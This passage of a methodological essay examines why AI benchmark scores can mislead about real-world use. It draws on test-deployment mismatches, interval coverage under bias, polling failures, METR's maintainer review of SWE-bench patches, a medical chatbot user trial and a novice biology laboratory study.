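Freiesleben prefers an older approach, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. They define a capability by its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations to particular tasks and other capabilities. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, for example, reasoning includes tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms, and people who are good at it also tend to have a good working memory. A benchmark designer would specify these relations before writing any questions, then test the tasks and check whether the scores are related as the theory predicts. Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate differently to other abilities in language models than it does in humans. Starting from the human theory at least keeps the meaning of "reasoning" close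 to what users understand by it.

Kane agrees that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network of this kind, so Freiesleben's objection is mainly about emphasis. How much the objection matters depends on the claim. If a vendor advertises the assistant's "financial reasoning" and the manager concludes that it can handle disputes, the missing theory is a weakness. A manager who claims only that supervisors will accept 80% of the answers doesn't need a theory of reasoning, because the firm can observe acceptance.

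### What can differ between test and use

The most obvious difference is the mix of cases, such as the share of disputes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the range of cases as part of the claim. Its example is automated driving, where engineers specify the places, road types, weather and traffic in which a car is meant to operate. A good record under those conditions supports a claim about them, but extending the claim to snow or mountain roads requires more evidence.

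The system and its tools can differ even when the model is the same. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, according to the test organisers' results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

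ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on an earlier model from September, explains the two set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 98.6% in the adapted one. At medium effort, the standard score fell to 38.6%, while the adapted score was 98.4%. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

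Sampling error in the choice of games can't explain a gap of 30 points between two runs of one model on the same benchmark. Both scores are valid, and their relevance depends on the buyer's software. The adapted score is the better guide if that software keeps the model's earlier reasoning, while the standard score is closer if it passes on only short notes. The billing firm could have the same problem if its chat software drops the start of a long conversation, because the assistant would lose the account number halfway through a dispute.

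The grading standard may differ as well, for example if a supervisor objects to a correct answer because it would make an angry customer angrier. Expressing the grader's and the supervisor's judgements as percentages doesn't make them the same measure. Similarly, a rise of 0.10 in benchmark accuracy isn't equivalent to a change of 0.10 in the probability of a defect or in a client's losses (Reynolds, 2026, *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*). Anyone who wants to convert one into the other has to show how they are related.

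Results in real use also depend on the people who act on the output. Suppose a clerk reads each of the assistant's replies before sending it. The customer's experience then depends on how many mistakes the clerk catches, which may be fewer at the end of a long shift or when the replies are nearly always right. Reynolds cites research in which how well reviewers detected errors depended on, among other things, how common the errors were and the reviewers' workload and incentives. People working with a more accurate system can even get worse results if they rely on it too much or too little. The firm therefore can't assume that a human check removes a fixed share of errors.

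The date matters because both the system and the work change. A vendor may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and the firm may introduce new prices in February, making some of the assistant's answers out of date. Reynolds recommends testing on cases from a later period than those used in development, and agreeing in advance which changes will trigger a new test. After an update, the firm may still be able to use its questions, marking rules and records of how clerks review answers, but it will need new evidence about the answers if the model is substantially different.

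The firm would need to take just as much care if it ignored benchmarks and looked at its records of real use, as Lin and colleagues show. California required companies that tested automated cars to report disengagements, occasions when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. The companies chose different routes, vehicles and testing strategies, so a lower disengagement rate might reflect easier roads. The US road-safety regulator collects crash reports, but a raw count rises with the number of miles driven, some crashes appear in several reports, and companies differ in how much they find out about crashes.

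Analysts did better with 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver, because they could compare crashes per mile with a benchmark for human drivers. Their comparison still depends on matching the roads and conditions, and the mileage data came from a company with an interest in the result. The billing firm's complaints may have risen from 30 in January to 60 in February only because twice as many customers used the assistant. The count also leaves out customers who gave up without complaining.

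### When two sound studies do not join up

An evaluator who finds evidence for each step may still not have an argument. Reynolds calls this the non-composition principle and writes it as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Warr means that the evidence for an inference is strong enough for its intended use. Two inferences, C₁ and C₂, can each meet this standard while C₂ ∘ C₁, the combined inference that makes C₁ first and then C₂, does not.

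Reynolds illustrates this with a hypothetical example from legal work. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. Separately, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from an application that searches a legal database. A law firm would be wrong to treat these findings as proof that its final memos will be sound, even though both percentages are correct. Suppose that in 20% of memos the application fails to find a case that decides the issue. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the lawyers were checking for fabricated citations, so they had no reason to notice a missing one. As a result, a fifth of the final memos are seriously defective.

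Something similar has happened with real products. Vendors claimed in their advertising that their legal research tools would not hallucinate, or make things up, because the tools drew their answers from trusted legal databases. Reynolds reports that Magesh and colleagues tested such tools in a study published in 2025 and found no empirical evidence for the claim. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. The vendors had inferred a claim about the whole product from a fact about its database, without observing what the product wrote. These rates apply to the tools tested and may not hold for later versions.

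To find such gaps, Reynolds describes both ends of every inference with a typed record, which is a form with the same five fields each time. The source is what someone has observed and the target is what they want to make a claim about. In Reynolds's main example, the source is a developer's benchmark and the target is the work of a group of employment lawyers in Ontario:

| Field | Source: the developer's benchmark | Target: the law firm's use |
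|---|---|---|
| Object | A base model | The model with a legal database, search settings, instructions and a lawyer's review |
| Population | New questions written to set templates, with the legal texts supplied | Logged requests about termination clauses or reasonable notice |
| Conditions | The benchmark's prompt, tools and scorer | The firm's own database and review instructions |
| Outcome | The answer matches a reference answer | A substantive defect remains in the final memo |
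| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

The two columns differ in every field, even though "the model doing legal tasks" could describe both. Each difference needs its own evidence before the benchmark score can support a claim about the memos. The population field must contain a rule for which cases count, because a label such as "legal tasks" is too vague for checking whether two sets of cases match.

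Combining two studies can also give a wrong answer even when they match in all five fields. This could happen to the billing firm if it compared two assistants whose drafts its clerks check. Suppose each assistant writes 1,000 drafts. The one with the lower benchmark score writes 300 faulty drafts, mostly with obviously wrong amounts, and the clerks catch 285. The one with the higher score writes 100 faulty drafts, but these are fluent and plausible, and the clerks catch 75. Overall, the clerks catch 360 of the 400 faulty drafts, or 90%.

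A manager who knew only this average would expect 10% of each assistant's faulty drafts to reach customers, or 30 from the low scorer and 10 from the high scorer. The actual numbers are 15 and 25, so the high scorer sends customers more faulty replies even though it writes a third as many faulty drafts.

In Reynolds's notation, B is the benchmark score, D is the state of the draft and Z is the final result after review. The correct calculation is

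P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The manager used P(Z | D), the average result of review for a faulty draft, in place of P(Z | D, B), the result for a faulty draft from an assistant with that particular score. Apart from lucky cancellations, the substitution works only if the score gives no further information about the review once we know the state of the draft. Comparing the records won't reveal this problem. Someone has to suspect that good systems make errors that are harder to spot, and the review study has to have kept separate results for each system.

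Published averages often make such checks impossible. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared the results for 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark. The average score changed by a median of 0.7 percentage points. Results on individual questions changed by a median of 6.8 points, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out. A buyer whose customers often include irrelevant details can't see this if the developer publishes only the average. Reynolds therefore wants developers to keep results for individual items and make them available for checking, through a secure arrangement if they can't publish them.

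### Testing the target directly

The law firm's simpler option is to test the complete application on its own requests. Reynolds works through an invented study with 200 past requests of each type. Before the application writes anything, two lawyers list the legal authorities each memo needs. The application then drafts the memos, other lawyers review them, and scorers count the substantive defects that remain. The firm decides beforehand to approve a type of request only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no final memo contains a citation that doesn't lead to a source.

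For termination clauses, one of the 200 final memos is defective. The upper bound is 2.35%, so the firm can approve this use. When the experimenters add irrelevant cases near the top of the search results, two memos are defective and the bound rises to 3.11%. The firm would need to test more cases to know whether the application is good enough under those conditions. For reasonable notice, 18 memos are defective and two contain citations that lead nowhere, so this use fails.

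These conclusions don't rely on the developer's benchmark. Reynolds calls this replacement, because direct evidence from the setting of use takes the place of an argument from the benchmark. The local study didn't confirm the benchmark, since the firm tested one application with one benchmark score, which can't explain why some memos failed and others didn't. To find out whether the benchmark predicts defects, the firm would have to run several systems with different scores on the same requests. Even with a nomological network behind it, a claim that the model has strong "legal reasoning" wouldn't show whether the application finds the right cases or whether lawyers notice its mistakes.

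This kind of evidence has to come from the organisation that uses the system. A developer can document the model, the test items and the scoring, but only the law firm can sample its own requests and see what its lawyers change in the output. The law firm also needs the developer to tell it when the model changes.

The connections between studies need their own check because developers, buyers and academics usually produce evidence about AI separately, and someone else assembles it later. Kane's warning about the weakest link in a chain applies to links that already form a chain. One could object that this adds nothing to Kane, who already requires an argument to be coherent and complete, since a complete argument would include every assumption about how one study connects to the next. Reynolds accepts this and doesn't claim to have found a gap in Kane's theory.

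That reply defends the audit as a practical tool, but evidence that the audit works would strengthen the case for it. The legal results are invented, and Reynolds suggests studying whether evaluators who use the audit detect more failures than those who don't. As with any approach based on claims, an evaluator can also keep narrowing a failed claim until it passes. Writing down the claim and the results that would defeat it in advance makes this harder. The billing firm would still have to decide whether a claim that covers only questions about due dates justifies the cost of running the assistant.

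## What happens to a 95% interval when the test differs from real use?

The billing firm's interval, 81.5% to 88.5%, is for accuracy on questions like those its staff wrote. Suppose the assistant's true accuracy is 85% on such questions but 83% on customers' questions. A small change in the mix of questions could cause this difference. Disputes might make up 25% of the test but 31% of customers' questions, while the assistant gets 93% of routine questions and 61% of disputes right in both settings. The firm's nominal 95% interval would then contain the accuracy on customers' questions only about 80% of the time.

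### Coverage with a fixed difference

As an estimate of deployment accuracy, a score has two kinds of error:

score = d + b + e

Here d is deployment accuracy, and b is generalized accuracy minus deployment accuracy, or 2 points in the example. b stays the same when the firm draws new questions from the same source. The random error e changes with each draw and averages zero, and its typical size is the standard error, SE.

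The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, so it contains d whenever b + e lies between −1.96 SE and +1.96 SE. Subtracting b and dividing by SE gives the same condition in another form: e/SE must lie between −1.96 − b/SE and 1.96 − b/SE. In a large sample, e/SE approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Φ(z) is the share of that distribution below z, then

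Coverage = Φ(1.96 − b/SE) − Φ(−1.96 − b/SE)

When b is zero, this is 0.975 − 0.025, or 95%. The result is the same whether the test is too easy or too hard by a given amount. Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) gives the same formula with 2 in place of 1.96.

For the firm's 400 questions, SE is 1.8 points and b/SE is 1.12, so coverage is Φ(0.84) − Φ(−3.08), or about 80%. The table repeats the calculation for other test sizes, with accuracy near 85% and b at 2 points. Its last column gives the number of randomly chosen customer questions that would estimate deployment accuracy equally well.

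| Test questions | SE (points) | b/SE | Coverage of the 95% interval | Equivalent random customer questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.56 | 91% | 76 |
| 400 | 1.8 | 1.12 | 80% | 177 |
| 1,600 | 0.9 | 2.24 | 39% | 266 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 | 5.60 | 0.01% | 309 |

Adding questions lowers coverage because the interval narrows around the test accuracy of 85%, while the deployment accuracy is 83%. With 100 questions, the interval is 14 points wide and usually includes both values. With 10,000, it typically runs from 84.3% to 85.7%. It would include 83% only if the score were 83.7% or lower, which is 3.6 standard errors below 85%.

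The extra questions still reduce the score's mean squared error, the average squared distance from deployment accuracy. This error is b² + SE², and the extra questions shrink SE² but leave b² at 0.02², or 0.0004. For a random sample of m customer questions, b is zero, so the mean squared error is about (0.85 × 0.15)/m, which equals 0.0004 when m is about 319 (353 if accuracy is exactly 83%). With a 2-point difference, no number of staff-written questions can give a lower mean squared error than about 319 random customer questions.

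Raising the confidence level helps little. A 99% interval uses a multiplier of 2.58 instead of 1.96, so it is 31% wider. For the 400-question test, the wider interval raises coverage of deployment accuracy from 80% to 93%, still short of 99%. For the 10,000-question test, coverage rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. To reach 95% on the larger test, the firm would need a multiplier of about 7.2, which it could calculate only if it already knew b.

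Widening the interval works when the original calculation understated the random error, as it does for grouped questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) gives an example from GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems generated from templates. When the problems came from only a few sources, coverage of the usual interval fell from 99% to 54%, and widening it to match the real variation restored coverage to 93–98%. Those intervals were centred correctly on average, whereas the billing firm's is centred 2 points too high.

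### Large unrepresentative samples

Pollsters have known this problem for much longer than AI evaluators, and elections eventually tell them how wrong they were. Meng's analysis starts from an exact formula for the difference between the average in a sample and the average in the population:

Error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population sampled, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the whole population. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation, which is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. Under random sampling, ρ averages zero, and in a large population it stays very close to zero. If people with one kind of answer are more likely to respond, ρ settles at a nonzero value, and collecting more responses in the same way does not remove the correlation.

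Meng applies this to the 2016 US presidential election. By a rough guess, the late polls together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Suppose half of all voters supported Donald Trump, and 0.95% of his supporters answered a poll, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The polls would then show Trump's support at 47.5%, an error of 2.5 points. The 2.3 million responses would be about as accurate as a random poll of 400 people, which typically has an error of that size. Yet the usual 95% interval would extend only 0.06 points on each side of 47.5%, and so would miss the true 50%.

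The corresponding ρ is −0.005, close to what Meng estimated from a large survey after the votes were counted. People underestimate the damage because such a small correlation looks harmless. Meng sums up the resulting "Big Data Paradox" as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that the problem comes from error bars that include only sampling error when they should include total error.

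Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found the same pattern in a 60,000-person survey before the 2024 election, even though the pollsters had matched respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. The state samples ranged from 85 people in Vermont to 4,222 in Texas, but each estimated Trump's vote share only as accurately as a random sample of 12 to 22 people would.

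COVID-19 vaccination gave researchers another chance to compare surveys with the truth, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, examined three surveys of how many adults had received a first dose. Their errors by mid-May 2021 were:

| Survey | Typical responses | Overestimate (points) | Range if the CDC count was off by 5% |
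|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 | 14–20 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 | 11–17 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 | 1–7 |

A survey the size of Delphi–Facebook has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points, and an interval that narrow had almost no chance of containing the CDC figure. The 95% intervals from Axios–Ipsos contained it in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the 250,000 weekly Facebook responses estimated the national rate no better than 10 random responses would have.

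Part of the cause was visible in the data. The Facebook survey had too few adults without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated. Their share was nearly 20 points too low even after weighting (counting some groups' answers more heavily to match the population). But the Census survey weighted by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points. Similarly, the billing firm could adjust its score for the share of disputes, and the score would still be wrong if customers' disputes are harder than the ones its staff invented.

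Axios–Ipsos did well because it recruited people more carefully, including some without internet access at home. Its small sample helped only by making its intervals wide enough to include the true value despite a modest bias. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 2,700 respondents overestimated vaccination by 14% on average. That error was smaller than the 37% error of a survey with 25,000 respondents, but far larger than random error could explain.

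The designers of the Facebook survey, Reinhart and Tibshirani, disputed the verdict on it in *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier draft. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination but said they had built it to detect trends and compare places. They calculated that it ranked the states by vaccination rate in late March as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people would have. Their objection is sound for rankings but weaker for trends in vaccination, because the survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May and so exaggerated the increase. The value of b depends on the quantity being estimated, so a dataset with a large b for one purpose may still be useful for another.

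Meng's formula applies directly when an AI evaluator grades some of a system's real conversations. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, point out that conversations often reach a human grader because someone complained or flagged them. They simulated this with PRISM, a dataset in which people rated language models' responses for satisfaction. When responses users had rejected were about twice as likely to enter the sample, the bias remained as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time.

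Questions that staff invent aren't a sample of customers' questions, so f and ρ have no clear meaning for the billing test. The coverage formula still applies because it uses only b and SE.

A grader can also create an error that more questions do not reduce. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that language models gave to other systems' answers. If one of these judges tends to overrate a particular system, it does so across questions, so the error doesn't average out. With a single judge scoring from 0 to 5, even unlimited questions could not reveal a difference between two systems smaller than 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark. This error almost disappeared when the judge chose the better of two answers, but systems then won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first.

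### Doubt about an assumption

The coverage formula applies to many repetitions with a known b, but a manager usually has one interval and some doubt about whether the test resembles real use. The manager can combine that doubt with the uncertainty in the interval if it is a credible interval, which gives a probability for this particular case.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the calculation for estimates of catastrophic risk. They observe that an expert's calculation gives the probability of an event if the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability of the event itself, one also has to consider what happens if the argument is flawed:

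P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

For the billing firm, let X mean that the interval contains deployment accuracy, and let A mean that customers' questions are similar enough to the test's. Suppose the manager has a 95% credible interval that assumes A is true, and thinks A is 70% likely. The first part of the sum is 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%. The second part is 30% multiplied by the chance of X if A is false. Nobody has estimated that chance, but it must be between 0 and 1, so the probability that the interval contains deployment accuracy is between 66.5% and 96.5%.

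The upper end is hard to justify, since it requires the interval to be right every time the assumption is wrong. If the test is very large and its interval very narrow, the interval will usually miss the true value when the assumption is false, and the probability that it is right will be close to 66.5%. Using a 99% credible interval changes the range to between 69.3% and 99.3%. Unless the manager has some reason to trust the interval when the assumption is false, raising the stated level can't guarantee a probability above 70%.

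Claims about real use often need several assumptions. Suppose the manager thinks each of four assumptions has a 90% chance of being true: the questions are similar, the tools are the same, the supervisors agree with the grader, and nothing important changes before the end of March. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and the chance that the 95% interval holds for real use could be as low as 62%.

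These probabilities are judgements, and two sensible managers could choose different ones. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are rarely available but argue that crude ones can still change how we read a calculation. They also note that extra doubt can raise or lower a probability. But a probability that starts at 95% has much more room to fall than to rise. Independent evidence for an assumption, such as a count of disputes in old chats, raises P(A) and narrows the range.

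### When nobody knows the size of b

The coverage formula can be useful even though b is usually unknown. A manager who applies the usual interval to customers is already assuming that b is zero, and seldom has evidence for it.

The formula also shows that coverage falls to about 50% when b equals the distance from the score to either end of the interval. For the firm's 400 questions, that distance is 3.5 points, and b would be that large if disputes made up 36% of customers' questions. For 10,000 questions, the distance is 0.7 points, and a share of 27% would be enough. Someone who knows the billing department can probably judge whether such shares are plausible, even without an exact estimate.

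Past errors can be used to estimate b roughly. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compares 10,443 US election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the results and finds that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin of error, compared with the 5% expected from sampling error alone. It concludes that the real uncertainty is about double the stated margin. Kotak and Moore reached a similar conclusion about polls taken a week before an election, according to Counts, writing for the University of California.

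Chooi used the average data defect correlation from 2016 to correct the 2024 survey. This reduced the typical error in the estimates of Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the bias was similar in both years, and Chooi warns that the bias might be different next time. AI evaluators have more reason to worry about such a change, since a new model may fail on different questions from the old one.

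Test results alone are not enough to estimate b. Meng explains that a sample contains no direct information about how the people in it differ from everyone else, because it contains only people who were included. The billing firm could start to estimate or bound b by marking a random sample of its customers' chats.

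## How large is the gap where both the test and real use were measured?

A few studies have measured the same AI systems, or even the same answers, both on a test and in conditions closer to real use. In one, a benchmark's automated tests scored AI-written code about 24 points higher than people who maintain that kind of code did. In another, chatbots named a relevant medical condition in 95% of written cases, but people who consulted those chatbots named one only about a third of the time. A confidence interval usually allows a few points for sampling error, so it would not have indicated gaps this large. The studies differ in what they change between the test and the more realistic conditions, such as who marks the answers or who asks the questions, and some measure an effect on people's work that can't be subtracted from a test score.

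### Would a maintainer accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. An AI system reads a description of a bug or missing feature and writes a patch, or change to the code. The patch counts as a success if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the patch before merging it into the project. Even if the patch fixes the bug, the maintainer may reject it because it is hard to read, doesn't follow the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't check.

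In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of this difference in standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. The oldest model was from mid-2024 and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They applied their usual standards, except that they ignored missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any.

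Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, models scored on average 24.2 percentage points higher on the automated tests than with the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

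For comparison, a score of 60% on all 500 problems has a 95% interval of about 4 points on each side. If someone used that score to estimate the share of patches maintainers would accept, an error of 24 points would be more than five times that margin.

METR repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Analysis | Gap in points (standard error) | Widening of the gap in points per year (standard error) |
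|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that were the best at release, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap appears in every row, but the evidence that it is widening is much weaker. A 95% interval for the adjusted trend runs from about −1 to 20 points a year, and for scikit-learn the estimate is that the gap is narrowing. METR treats the trend as only suggestive.

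The unadjusted gap of 34.9 points is the relevant one for predicting whether these maintainers would merge a patch. The adjusted gap is better for judging how far the models' patches fall short of human ones, but it is less certain than its standard error suggests, because METR left out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. A Wilson interval for 68% of 47 patches runs from about 54% to 80%. The two published gaps imply that a baseline of 54% would give an adjusted gap of about 15 points, and a baseline of 80% about 29. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the adjusted gap look wider.

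Maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from poor style to failure to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due only to code quality. Small flaws don't explain the whole gap. Even when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models scored roughly half as high as they did on the automated tests.

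The 24-point gap applies to first drafts, because the models had one attempt and could not revise their patches after feedback. Human developers usually can, so METR does not present the result as a comparison of AI systems with people on equal terms. It also does not claim that the models are incapable of writing code that maintainers would accept, since better instructions might fix many of the problems. Nor does it claim that benchmarks carry no information or that people should stop using them to compare models.

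### Tests that reject correct solutions

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, a solution could pass only if it was written in a particular way. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. These flaws remained after an earlier screening in which three experts reviewed every problem.

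The auditors chose problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If no one could pass those without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only about 3 points above the best published score of 80.9%.

OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could recall details of some problems or solutions from training, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. Memorised solutions make the score too high as a measure of programming ability, strict tests make it too low, and the score alone doesn't show which error is larger.

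OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. Many of the tests were too strict, but others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

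METR checked 27 problems for overly strict tests and found only one where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept. That result may still be consistent with these audits, because one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, and METR did not pick problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed. For the five models in METR's study, the tests were too lenient on balance, and correcting for the wrongly rejected patches hardly changed the result. The balance may differ for a stronger model, because once a model solves nearly all the sound problems, most of its remaining failures will be on the flawed ones.

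Some newer benchmarks include the maintainers' standard in their grading. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses criteria written by open-source maintainers and gives no credit to a solution that fails an essential one. In October 2026 the highest score was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5. This score does not show that the gap METR measured persists, because the tasks are different and Cognition does not report how the same solutions score on automated tests alone.

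### When a patient asks the questions

The programming study changed only the marking. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) kept the medical cases and the marking the same and changed who presented the cases to the model.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill at home, with conditions from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches. Participants read a scenario as if it had happened to them, chose a course of action ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

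When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, so the models' own score overestimated users' performance by at least 60 percentage points. The gap was smaller for choosing a course of action, which the models did correctly in 56.3% of cases and their users in fewer than 44.2%.

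The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with users, depending on the model, so part of the gap arose before the user had to decide anything. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that users gave incomplete information at the start of 16. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models could also respond very differently to similar messages. When two users described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in nearly the same way, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

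The rest of the loss came when users chose among the suggestions. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which only about a third were relevant. The users' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the "preformulation gap". Test cases reach the model as clear summaries, but in a clinic a doctor has to build the summary by asking the patient questions. The billing firm's test has the same weakness if its staff wrote each question with the account number and the disputed amount already included.

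The researchers also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They selected 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions matching a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Overall, the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model acting as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, which is closer to the human result but still at least 26 points too high. Subtracting 26 points would not have fixed the predictions for individual scenarios, because the simulated patients and the real participants did well in different ones.

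To estimate the harm done by the chatbots, we need to compare their users with the control group rather than with the models working alone. The control group also did much worse than the models. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), and it chose the right course of action about as often as they did. The chatbots therefore did not help on either measure, even though they could nearly always name a relevant condition on their own.

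The participants were imagining an illness, and people who are really ill may be more careful or more frightened. Each group gave 600 responses, so the sampling error for these ten scenarios is small, but ten scenarios cover only a few of the medical problems people bring to a chatbot. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, using models that are now old. They expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but leave open whether users will benefit.

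### Novices in a biology laboratory

Many researchers worry that language models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Part of the evidence is that leading models have outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, protocols and troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models help beginners in the laboratory.

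The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks, with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using language models. They randomly assigned 76 participants to have internet access without AI tools, and 77 to have internet access plus the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which together model the steps for producing a virus.

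Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

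Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A model that pooled all the tasks gave an estimated 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this model after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

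This trial doesn't give a gap in percentage points, because a written test measures whether a model can answer a question, while the trial measures how much access to the model changes what a person achieves. A model could answer every question correctly and still not help beginners if they can find the same advice online or if the hard part is the manual work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

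The models also made mistakes that beginners could not easily spot. They often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA assembly task, and the AI group requested the right ones at about the same rate as the internet group. Expert users might have noticed the errors or asked better questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that more user training could help, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. But on the cell culture task, people who used the models more did no better.

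The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They simplified some of the tasks, and both the models and people's skill in using them have changed since the summer of 2025.

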